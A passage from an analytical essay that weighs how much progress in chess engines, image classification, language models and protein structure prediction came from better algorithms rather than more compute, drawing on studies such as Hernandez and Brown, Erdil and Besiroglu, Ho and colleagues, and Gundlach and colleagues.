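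Hardware's share is even smaller in a Stockfish developer's estimate for 2010 to 2022. Magnum (2022), in *Software vs hardware*, another TalkChess thread, quotes the developer as saying that software gains were worth about a 400-fold speedup and hardware gains about tenfold. Hardware's share of the doublings, calculated from these figures, would be 28%. The estimate measures how much longer the old engine would need to match the new one, so it corresponds to Christiano's second match, where software's contribution tends to look larger.

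The two matches give different answers because an engine gains less and less from extra compute. The last doubling on Stockfish 8's curve added only 14 Elo. At that rate, another 200 Elo would take about 14 more doublings, or roughly 16,000 times as much compute. An old engine that has reached the flat part of its curve may therefore need an enormous amount of compute to catch a newer one. In the first match, the new engine only has to reach a modest level that the old engine could reach on the hardware of its day.

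This may also explain why some chess programmers give software so much credit. In *The future of computer chess*, syzygy (2025) argues that a version of Stockfish from before it adopted neural networks would easily beat the best engines of 2005 on 2005 hardware, even if those engines had 1,000 times as long to think. The claim is plausible because the returns to extra time shrink quickly, but it was made on a forum and has no published test behind it.

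Hippke's experiments use different engines, periods and levels of play, so comparing their results doesn't show how much of the software gain came from adapting engines to bigger computers. A complete version of Christiano's test would use the same two engines in both matches and reproduce the old machine's memory as well as its speed.

### Neural networks and the compute used to train them

Stockfish 8, which Hippke slowed down to imitate older computers, has no neural network. Stockfish 12 added one in September 2020, so his comparison of Stockfish 3 with Stockfish 13 includes the network's effect. The network is small and reuses most of its previous calculation after each move, so it runs quickly on an ordinary processor. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a study of human chess results, puts Stockfish 12's improvement over Stockfish 11 at roughly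 130 Elo.

The compute-equivalent gain from this change depends heavily on how Elo is converted into compute. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses a formula based on the Stockfish project's tests, in which a gain of ΔE Elo points equals a speedup of e^(ΔE/143). By that formula, 130 Elo corresponds to about a 2.5-fold speedup. But at the top of Hippke's curve for Stockfish 8, sixteen times as much compute added 97 Elo, so 130 Elo would correspond to more than a sixteenfold increase. The engines and thinking times differ, so neither number is exact.

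People also disagree about whether to count the neural network as software progress. The forum user mclane (2025), in *The future of computer chess*, argues that powerful graphics processors made it possible for programmers to replace hand-tuned rules for judging positions with neural networks. The finished engine doesn't need such a processor to play, so comparing old and new engines on the same laptop would attribute the whole 130 Elo to software and leave out the hardware used in development.

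Christiano's proposal would preferably exclude any part of an engine that took more compute to produce than the old engine's developers could have used. This would apply to neural networks that took large amounts of compute to train and to precomputed tables of endgame positions. Where these can't be excluded, he wants experimenters to measure how much they contribute.

Counting training compute changes the answer more in Go than in chess. According to a commenter on Christiano's post, KataGo, a neural network program, reaches a strong amateur rank on a single processor core with only one search step per move, while older programs can't reach that rank even on large computing clusters. If only the compute used during play counts, almost all of that gain is algorithmic. But the commenter attributes most of it to hardware, because training such networks became practical only on newer machines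 and the search methods are fairly old.

People can accept the KataGo result and still disagree about whether compute or algorithms caused it. The strong network needed the training compute, but earlier programmers with the same compute would also have needed to know how to design and train such a network. The two contributions overlap, as they do on problems in a cross-era test that only a new program on a new computer can solve.

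A recent attempt to train a chess program with limited compute shows how closely compute and algorithms are linked. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a program that learned by playing itself largely stopped improving about 400 Elo below the upper end of the study's range for Stockfish 13. It levelled off at a similar strength whether it used 64 or 400 searches per move, and longer training seemed likely to add only tens of Elo points.

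Closing the gap would therefore probably take a different training recipe, according to the study, which suggests larger networks, more search during the training games, less reuse of old games and a larger store of past games to learn from. Some of these changes would require more compute, so the study recommends comparing the strength they add at equal total compute.

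## How much of the progress in image classification came from algorithms?

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that better algorithms produced between 25% and 71% of the gains in image classification, depending on which two networks they compared. Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet, where the main task is to sort pictures into about 1,000 categories. The usual training set has 1.28 million labelled images. Researchers report a network's top-1 accuracy, the percentage of test images for which its first guess is right, or its top-5 accuracy, the percentage for which the right label is among its five best guesses.

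The best reported error rate in the ImageNet contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). AlexNet beat its rivals by about 11 percentage points in 2012, and it is the baseline in both of the main studies of algorithmic progress.

### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Using open-source versions of later networks, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1% fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Some of the networks that set efficiency records during that period are listed below.

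| Network | Passes through the training data | Billion operations per image | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90 | 0.77 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 20 | 0.14 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 4 | 0.39 | 44× |

GoogLeNet used more compute per image than AlexNet but needed far fewer passes through the training images. ShuffleNet needed more passes than GoogLeNet but used much less compute per image. Hernandez and Brown credit the gains to several changes, including networks with fewer connections, shortcuts that carry signals past some layers, and automated searches for better designs. They tested only some of these directly. In one test, shrinking a ResNet-50 network to a size better suited to AlexNet's accuracy cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.1.

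The 44-fold figure depends on how long AlexNet's developers trained it. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, so most of the compute used in the last 28 passes improved accuracy by almost nothing. If training had stopped there, the gain would be 30-fold, which implies that the compute needed halved about every 18 months. The pace was similar at ResNet-50's higher accuracy, with a 10-fold gain over four years, or a halving every 17 months.

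Hernandez and Brown still think 44-fold is probably too low. They did little to tune the newer networks for AlexNet's level of accuracy, and their measurement starts after AlexNet's own breakthrough. The measurement also leaves out improvements that only show up at higher accuracy. VGG-11, for example, ended up more accurate than AlexNet but needed more compute to reach AlexNet's level.

Over the same period, Moore's law would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient. Given the 44-fold gain from algorithms, they supplied about 61% of the combined doublings in efficiency for someone who only wanted an AlexNet-level classifier. That is far above the one-fifth share calculated earlier for the largest AI training runs, whose compute grew much faster than Moore's law.

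### A model with separate limits for compute and data

Erdil and Besiroglu used the published results of 124 networks, extending a dataset that Thompson and colleagues had collected. They left out later re-implementations of old networks and any network designed by automated search. Their equation predicts top-1 accuracy, P, as the product of two S-shaped logistic curves:

P = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

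C stands for effective compute and D for effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. With the fitted values, and leaving out random error, they are

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(data).

Compute and data are measured as multiples of what AlexNet used, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The compute curve then gives 0.71 and the data curve 0.86, which multiply to a predicted accuracy of 61%, close to AlexNet's actual 63%. Because the curves are multiplied, a shortage of either input limits accuracy. With AlexNet's data and the methods of 2012, even unlimited compute would raise predicted accuracy to only 86%.

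The year terms represent algorithmic progress. Increasing compute tenfold adds about 0.35 to C, the same as 2.2 years of algorithmic progress, which implies that algorithms double effective compute about every eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to random resamples of their data, they found an average doubling time of nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

Better algorithms mostly helped networks use compute more effectively. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that more effective use of compute accounts for 4 to 11 times as much of the improvement as better use of data. The yearly gain in how effectively networks used data was too small to distinguish from zero.

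### The algorithmic share falls as compute and data grow

Erdil and Besiroglu divided the gains by calculating Shapley values for pairs of well-known networks. ResNeXt-101 was trained on the same dataset as AlexNet, while BiT-L and ViT-H/14 were also trained on much larger image collections. ViT-H/14 is a vision transformer, which applies the transformer design to images.

| Networks compared | Predicted gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
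|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 24.0 | 70.6% | 29.3% | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | 24.8 | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% |
| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-H/14 | 7.2 | 30.1% | 45.3% | 24.5% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 6.6 | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

The share due to algorithms is therefore much smaller for the later gains, even though the task is the same. The equation assumes a constant rate of algorithmic progress, so the decline comes mainly from faster growth in compute and data and doesn't show that algorithmic progress slowed down.

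Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a summary of the paper, attributes roughly 45% of progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. This split fits the step from AlexNet to ViT-H/14 well but not the other rows.

A rough check gives a similar result. ViT-H/14 used about 4 × 10²¹ operations in training, according to *GATE* (2025), a paper that models the economic effects of AI automation. AlexNet used 4.7 × 10¹⁷, so compute grew about 8,500-fold, or 13 doublings. If algorithms added the equivalent of one doubling every nine months, they would have added nearly 11 over the roughly eight years between the two networks, or 45% of the total, ignoring data.

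### How reliable the estimates are

The same calculation shows how uncertain the shares are. Algorithms would account for 23% of the doublings between AlexNet and ViT-H/14 if they doubled effective compute every 25 months, the slow end of the interval, and 65% if they did so every 4 months, the fast end. Erdil and Besiroglu's table gives single values, which make the shares look much more precise than they are.

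The main problem is the small dataset. Several quite different sets of parameter values fit it almost equally well, and in 2 to 5% of the resamples the fitting procedure produced a different set. Erdil and Besiroglu also had to favour values near zero, because the data terms otherwise took unrealistic values in about 5% of the resamples. Because they had too few early networks to estimate how the rate of progress changed, they assumed it was constant, so their equation can't show whether algorithms advanced steadily or in bursts.

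The evidence on data is especially thin. In a discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress* on the online forum LessWrong, one of the paper's authors points out that more than half of the networks used the same training set. Developers who used more images usually trained on a different collection first and then on ImageNet, which isn't the same as having more ImageNet images.

According to the paper, the equation also assumes that extra compute can substitute for better algorithms, and the data include too few unusual combinations of the two to test this. The estimates are therefore more reliable for networks typical of their year than for hypothetical ones, such as AlexNet with today's compute.

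One test does support the shares. Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, a one-point gain near the top may deserve more weight than one lower down. Erdil and Besiroglu divided the progress between compute and algorithms again, using a scale that gives gains near the top more weight, and no algorithmic share changed by more than two percentage points.

Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months also falls well within the interval around Erdil and Besiroglu's nine-month estimate. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that Hernandez and Brown found slower progress partly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, and that their own method captures improvements in the software libraries that run networks on graphics processors. The second explanation seems weaker, because a faster library performs the same operations in less time, and both studies measure compute in operations. Faster libraries could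 still matter for networks whose compute Erdil and Besiroglu had to infer from training time.

### Updating a network from 1989

A direct experiment avoids many of these statistical problems. In *Deep Neural Nets* (2022), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network that reads handwritten digits and then added modern methods one at a time. The network had only 9,760 adjustable parameters and learned from 7,291 small images. The original images are probably lost, so he made a similar set from MNIST, a later collection of digits.

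Karpathy's copy of the network misread 82 of 2,007 test images, or 4.09%. A modern way of scoring the network's mistakes during training raised the number to 87, and a newer method for adjusting the parameters lowered it to 72. Shifting the training images by up to one pixel to vary them cut the errors to 43. He then switched off some of the network's units at random during training, a method called dropout, and changed how the units respond to their inputs, which left 32 errors, or 1.59%.

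Erdil and Besiroglu describe this as an improvement without additional compute or data. It used no additional data, and the finished network took no more compute to run, but training went from 23 passes to 80 and took almost four times as long. Karpathy found that extra passes alone didn't help the original network much, so the improvement needed both the new methods and the additional training compute.

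He also tried about seven times as many training images. The table shows the number of errors for each combination.

| Training images | Original methods | Modern methods |
|---|---|---|
| 7,291 | 82 | 32 |
| 50,000 | 54 | 24 |

Modern methods remove 50 errors if they are added before the extra data and 30 if they are added after it, out of a total reduction of 58. Averaging the two orders gives Shapley shares of 69% for methods and 31% for data, calculated from the table. The gains overlap because modern methods and extra data both keep the network from memorising its training images. The share for data also includes a lot of compute, since the run with more images and the original methods took about 30 times as many training steps as the original run.

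Some newer methods didn't help in a network this small. Karpathy built a tiny vision transformer with about as many parameters and operations as the 1989 network, and it couldn't match the older design. He notes that other later inventions, such as shortcuts between layers, matter only in much larger networks. Someone who took today's methods back to 1989 would therefore have made large gains at first, but would soon have needed a bigger computer.

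### Evidence from training contests

Newer experiments also show large algorithmic gains on small tasks. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 tiny colour images in ten categories, and programmers compete to train a network to 94% accuracy on it as quickly as possible. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) describes a method that reaches this accuracy with 3.6 × 10¹⁴ operations on one Nvidia A100 processor. The best system of 2011 reached 80.5% and used 26 times as much compute, so Jordan attributes the whole improvement to algorithms.

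He is right about those two systems. But the contest rewards low compute, so its winners are bound to make algorithms look important. Compute still helped at higher accuracy, since Jordan needed 20 times as many operations to reach 96% as to reach 94%.

The contest also suggests a slower pace than the ImageNet studies do. The best single-processor method of 2019 took the equivalent of about 10.4 seconds on an A100, so Jordan's result works out to a halving of the time roughly every three years. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* (2026) gives a later record of 1.98 seconds, roughly in line with that pace. These speedups come from better use of the processor as well as better algorithms. The contest attracts much less effort than ImageNet did, so it is weak evidence about the pace on ImageNet.

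Jordan also tested how much one change to the network's starting values helped when combined with different improvements. Adding it to a slow early version that needed 21 passes through the data saved about three passes, and removing it from the final version, which needed about 10, added about three. Saving three passes is a larger proportional gain in the faster version. The change's compute-equivalent gain therefore depends on which other improvements are already in place, so a single figure for it would be misleading.

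Another contest compared training algorithms, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters, using the same networks, data and hardware. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning entry trained networks about 28% faster than a strong existing method, averaged over eight tasks. On an ImageNet vision transformer, it took less than half as long. Only one entry could reliably train the other ImageNet network, a ResNet, to its target within the time limit. The contest's modest gains don't contradict Hernandez and Brown, because much of the 44-fold gain since AlexNet came from new network designs, which the contest excludes.

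None of these results replaces the earlier estimates, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses the nine-month figure with its interval of 4 to 25 months.

The estimates also leave out the compute that researchers spend on finding better algorithms. Hernandez and Brown count only EfficientNet's final training run, not the automated search that produced its design. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter argues that algorithmic progress would stall without growing compute, because researchers need many experiments to find which ideas work. Another replies that most of these experiments are small, so halting only the largest training runs would do little to slow them. The estimates can't settle this disagreement because they include only the compute used to train each finished network.

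## How much of the progress in language models came from algorithms?

The standard estimate for language models is that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues obtained it by fitting the equation introduced earlier, in which effective model size and effective data grow at a steady rate. They found that growth in compute contributed more to progress than algorithms did. Newer experiments suggest that most of the algorithmic gain came from the transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with compute. That makes it harder to say how much of the progress came from compute and how much from algorithms.

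### An estimate from published models

Ho and colleagues started from 231 models whose size, amount of training text and test results were known, and used at most three from any one paper. The tests used three standard text collections, two of them taken from Wikipedia. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and its error, or loss, is larger when it gave a low probability to the one that actually came next.

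"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In the chosen version, effective model size grew at a continuous rate of about 0.06 a year and effective data at about 0.9. Effective compute therefore grew by a factor of e^0.96, or about 2.6, a year, doubling roughly every 8.7 months (calculated from the rounded values). The paper's median estimate from random resamples is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

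The data determine the sum of the rates a and b much better than either rate alone, because resamples of the data that raise one estimate tend to lower the other. The fit therefore can't reliably show whether better algorithms mainly saved parameters or training text.

The 22,000-fold gain from algorithms comes from extrapolating this trend from 2014 to 2023 with a halving time of about 7.5 months. A halving time of 8.4 months would give about 7,400-fold over the same nine years, and the two ends of the interval for the halving time would give about 190-fold and 17 million-fold (calculated). Ho and colleagues note that they never observed a gain as large as 10,000-fold between actual models in their data.

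The figure for compute growth is also approximate. Ho and colleagues put it at a million-fold, or six orders of magnitude, while Gundlach and colleagues put it at seven. Using seven instead of six would lower algorithms' share of the doublings from 42% to 38%.

The shares are lower when Ho and colleagues divide the predicted improvement between pairs of actual models. In the table, the 2012 model is a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads text one word at a time. The LSTM is a more elaborate RNN. The shares are sums of the published Shapley values.

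| Models compared | Larger models and more data | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| RNN (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) to transformer (2018) | 79% | 21% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

The 21% for the step from the LSTM to the transformer is based on two years of average algorithmic progress for the 2018 model. The main equation includes a model's date but not its design, so the figure doesn't measure the value of the transformer design. When Ho and colleagues added a term for the transformer, they estimated its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2-fold (interval 3.3 to 46), or nearly two years of progress at their average rate.

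### Whitfill's objection

The equation assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that this assumption can badly distort the result, because laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work.

Suppose laboratories with better methods use less data because they can already beat their rivals. Models trained on a lot of data would then tend to have worse algorithms, and extra data would seem to help less than it does. As a result, the equation would attribute too much of the progress to the passage of time.

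Whitfill found a possible sign of this in β, the exponent that describes how quickly error falls as training data grows. Ho and colleagues estimated β at about 0.04, while experiments that varied the data and kept the algorithms fixed gave about 0.37. The estimated rate of algorithmic progress is the yearly improvement divided by β, so using the experimental value would make that rate about nine times lower.

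This correction divides the growth rate by nine, so it reduces the total gain by much more than a factor of nine. A 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold, the halving time would rise to about six years, and algorithms' share of the doublings would drop from 42% to about 7% (calculated).

Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate, and the gap between the exponents may have other causes. Ho and colleagues attribute it to the range of compute in their data, where steep and shallow scaling curves look much alike. The estimated rate of algorithmic progress could also be too low rather than too high, if the laboratories with the most data also have the best algorithms. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year appeared as 93% when better algorithms went with less data, and as 16.5% when they went with more.

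In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" to his own paper. But he also lists a separate 2025 estimate, by Whitfill and two colleagues, of about threefold progress a year, with an interval of 2- to 40-fold. The objection therefore makes the rate much less certain but doesn't establish that progress was nine times slower.

### What experiments can account for

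Whitfill suggests avoiding the problem with experiments, where researchers can set the compute and the algorithms themselves. Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments. They first changed one part of a small transformer at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error.

The largest gain in training efficiency, 87%, came from rescaling the network's signals before each attention step instead of after it. (Attention is how the transformer combines information from different words.) A newer procedure for adjusting the parameters increased efficiency by 67%, and a newer way of representing word order increased it by 44%. Different schedules for reducing the size of the adjustments made less than 5% difference.

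All the tested changes together, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, gave the 7.9-fold gain mentioned earlier. Gundlach and colleagues then added rough estimates from other studies:

- 2-fold for mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each word
- 3-fold for better training data
- 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into words and fragments

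That brings the total to about 76-fold, still some 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues suspected that the missing gains appear only at larger scales. To test this, they trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted the best results at each level of compute, C, to the equation

L = 1.9 + A/C^α.

The 1.9 is the part of the error that no amount of compute would remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the removable part of the error by about 19% for the transformer but only 14% for the LSTM (calculated), so the LSTM falls further behind as both get more compute.

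A transformer with several of its newer parts removed had an exponent of 0.089, close to that of the modern version. Those parts seem to save a similar proportion of compute at every scale tested.

Scale may also explain why other estimates of the transformer's advantage differ. Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold reduction in compute over an earlier design in English-to-French translation, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives a 10- to 50-fold reduction at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply a reduction of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels.

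Their second scale-dependent improvement is a better way to divide compute between network size and the amount of training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most extra compute for larger networks. By their rule, ten times as much compute meant a network about 5.4 times larger and only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model showed that the two should grow at about the same rate. Once models are large enough, the older rule becomes less efficient relative to the newer one as compute grows.

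### Extrapolating to the models of 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical compute budget for notable models in 2023. Gains in the last column are measured in doublings, and the shares in its second and third rows are calculated from the rounded gains.

| Source of the gain | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
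| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes included | about 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the total. The remaining difference of about 6.5-fold from Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain might come from better data, better ways of splitting text, or many small improvements that the experiments left out.

The gain is much smaller for developers with little compute. At 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold. Moore's law would have made hardware about 32 times more efficient over ten years, so at that scale algorithms may have improved more slowly than chips.

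These results depend on extrapolating far beyond the scaling experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. Even the biggest training runs in those experiments used roughly 100,000 times less compute than the 2023 budget (calculated from model sizes and amounts of text).

The total gain is very uncertain because small errors in the exponents change it greatly. If the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents is 25% larger or smaller, while the measured error at 10¹⁶ operations stays the same, the total ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain across that range.

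Poor tuning could also have made the LSTM look worse than it is. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They tuned both designs in the same way and checked that a two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version, but better settings might still narrow the gap. The Chinchilla figure assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, but for many models, nobody outside the laboratories knows what rule they used.

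According to Epoch AI, an earlier version of the paper extrapolated to about 10²³ operations and found a larger total gain, of more than 20,000-fold. The figure is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate, but it applies to more compute than the 2023 budget and extrapolates even further beyond the experiments.

### The rate depends on the baseline

Scale dependence also means there is no single rate of algorithmic progress, even for one series of models. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers whose compute grows 4.1 times each year, in line with the trend for notable models.

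The compute efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, because each new model is larger and LSTMs are at a greater disadvantage at larger scales. These models are always about twice as efficient as dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every word, so the growth rate relative to dense transformers is zero.

The first rate could be 63% even if nobody invented anything new during those years. An analyst who compared each year's model with an LSTM would record steady algorithmic progress, although only the amount of compute had changed. The 3,360-fold gain is also measured against an LSTM, so a developer who already had a modern transformer in 2023 would have gained far less by adopting the algorithms in the study.

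Ho and colleagues knew that scale could matter, and they tested versions of their equation in which the exponents changed over time. These versions predicted held-out results almost as well as the one they chose, so their data can't rule out that much of the 22,000-fold gain came from using a few improvements at larger scales.

### Newer estimates from benchmark scores

Prediction error is a narrow measure of what current models can do, so newer studies use scores on tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability, which allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

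They then related capability to training compute, F, with the equation

capability = k × ln(F) + b.

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because models within a family share the same training methods. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

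The estimate is very sensitive to k, which was estimated from only 12 models. One Llama family implies a 4-fold yearly saving in compute and another implies a 20-fold saving, and the full range is 1-fold to 50-fold. The method also holds k fixed over time, so it assumes that algorithmic improvements save the same proportion of compute at every scale. The study reports having too little data to test this assumption.

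*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given score falls after a model first reaches it. Scher wrote the analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies risks from advanced AI. He used an index that averages ten benchmarks and tracked the lowest compute needed for each of several scores from 2023 to 2025.

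The median saving was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted towards scores with better data was about 60-fold. Savings for individual scores ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Scher's overall guess, which also draws on other studies, is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

| Estimate | Held fixed | Yearly compute saving | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction, 2012 to 2023 | Prediction error | about 2.7× | 1.8 to 6.3× |
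| Benchmarks, most capable models | Estimated capability and k | about 6× | 1 to 50× |
| Benchmarks, models with the best algorithms for their date | Estimated capability and k | about 9× | 3 to 40× |
| Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | Score on a benchmark index | 16× or 60×, overall guess 20× | 2 to 200× |

The first row is calculated from the halving times. The higher rates in the other rows don't necessarily mean that algorithms have started to improve faster. Benchmark scores can also reflect training done after the main stage of learning from text, and the older study excluded this later training. Developers may also train models specifically to do well on popular tests.

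Catching up can also be faster than advancing the frontier. A developer can train a smaller model on text written by an existing one, a method called distillation, but Scher counts only the smaller model's training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their main estimate. Scher also uses each model's score at its highest reasoning setting, so a model that uses more inference compute can appear to need less training compute.

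A critic in the online discussion of Scher's analysis argued that the result was mostly due to a few models trained with unusually large amounts of compute. Grok 3, for example, was the first model in the data to reach one of the scores, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less compute. When Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and another large model, the weighted average dropped from 57-fold to 44-fold, while the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic withdrew that objection and agreed that threefold a year was too low, but still thought the method overestimated catch-up progress.

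*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that agree on a rate of about three- or fourfold a year, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first is Ho and colleagues' estimate for predicting text, the second is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third comes from the falling price of using openly available models. These quantities are so different that their rates could easily be similar by coincidence.

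### How to divide a gain that needs both

When an algorithm's gain varies with scale, the split between compute and algorithms depends on which changes first, even when gains are counted in doublings. The effect can be large. In small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, switching from the LSTM to the transformer cut the compute needed about 8-fold at an easier target and 29-fold at a harder one. Based on the transformer's fitted curve, it needed about 27 times as much compute for the harder target as for the easier one.

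Suppose a developer replaces an LSTM with a transformer and increases compute 27-fold, enough to take the transformer from the easier target to the harder one. An LSTM would need about 790 times the original compute to match the result. If the transformer comes first, it accounts for 8-fold of that gain and the extra compute for the remaining 100-fold. If the extra compute comes first, it accounts for 27-fold and the transformer for 29-fold. The shares below come from these gains.

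| Order of change | Compute's share | Transformer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer first | 69% | 31% |
| Compute first | 50% | 50% |
| Average of the two (Shapley value) | 59% | 41% |

The transformer's advantage grows from 8-fold to 29-fold only because the developer has both the new design and more compute. A method based on dates would count that growth as algorithmic progress, while someone who saw the transformer as a fixed 2017 invention could credit the growth to compute.

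*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A and T start out equal, doubling A alone does nothing, doubling T alone doubles capability, and doubling both quadruples it. Algorithms get none of the credit for the quadrupling if they improve first and half if they improve second, because better algorithms have no effect until compute grows too.

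Real language models aren't that extreme, since the transformer saved compute even in very small experiments. Anson Ho notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

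## Did methods or computing power bring about accurate protein structure prediction?

The evidence points mainly to methods. Training AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's breakthrough system of 2020, took roughly 1% of the compute used to train GPT-3, a language model from the same year. Yet Thompson and colleagues found that compute explains 87% of the variation in accuracy among protein prediction systems, nearly the same as for chess.

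A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Structure prediction means predicting that shape from the order of the amino acids. A program can't try every configuration, because a medium-sized protein might have 10³⁰⁰ of them. Measuring one structure in a laboratory can take months or years.

*The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) describes CASP, a blind contest that has tested prediction methods every two years since 1994. Entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have recently solved but not yet published. Some of these proteins resemble one with a known structure, which a program can use as a template. Proteins without a usable template, called free-modelling targets, are harder to predict.

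CASP's main score is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and find the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide). The score is the average of the four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈)/4

A prediction with 30% of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and 90% within 8 would score 65.

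### Methods before AlphaFold 2

In the late 1990s, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington developed Rosetta, which builds a structure from short fragments of known proteins. It swaps fragments at random and keeps combinations that look physically stable. More compute allows more attempts, so in 2005 the laboratory started Rosetta@home, which runs the search on volunteers' computers. Even so, the best median score on free-modelling targets was only about 40 in 2016.

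Physical simulation needs far more compute. The program calculates the forces between atoms, moves each atom slightly and repeats this billions of times. Folding@home has spread such simulations over volunteers' computers since 2000, and D. E. Shaw Research built special machines, called Anton, for them. In 2011 its researchers reported that they had used Anton to simulate the folding of 12 small proteins, none longer than about 80 amino acids. Longer proteins take more work per step and usually fold more slowly, so this approach never became a practical way to predict most structures.

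A third approach uses evolutionary evidence to infer which amino acids touch in the folded protein. If two touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. Programs can find such pairs by lining up the sequences of related proteins from many species in a table called a multiple sequence alignment. Around 2011, better statistical methods made it possible to separate pairs that touch from pairs that only seem linked because both touch a third amino acid. The calculation takes little computing power compared with simulation, but it needs many related sequences.

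Deep neural networks then learned to turn these patterns into maps of which amino acids touch. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) note in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that this work drew on rapid progress in computer vision, because the network treats both the patterns and the map as images. Part of the algorithmic progress in protein prediction therefore came from computer vision research.

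The first AlphaFold, which DeepMind entered in CASP in 2018, predicted the distance between each pair of amino acids and then adjusted a structure to fit the distances. Its median score on free-modelling targets was about 59, while the next best teams scored about 52. By another count, it averaged 70 on very difficult targets. If the targets were about as hard as in 2016, other teams, which were also using deep networks, achieved well over half of the rise from 40 to 59.

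### What AlphaFold 2 changed

In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* gives AlphaFold 2's average GDT_TS as 88 over 96 targets. Its median GDT_TS on free-modelling targets was 87.

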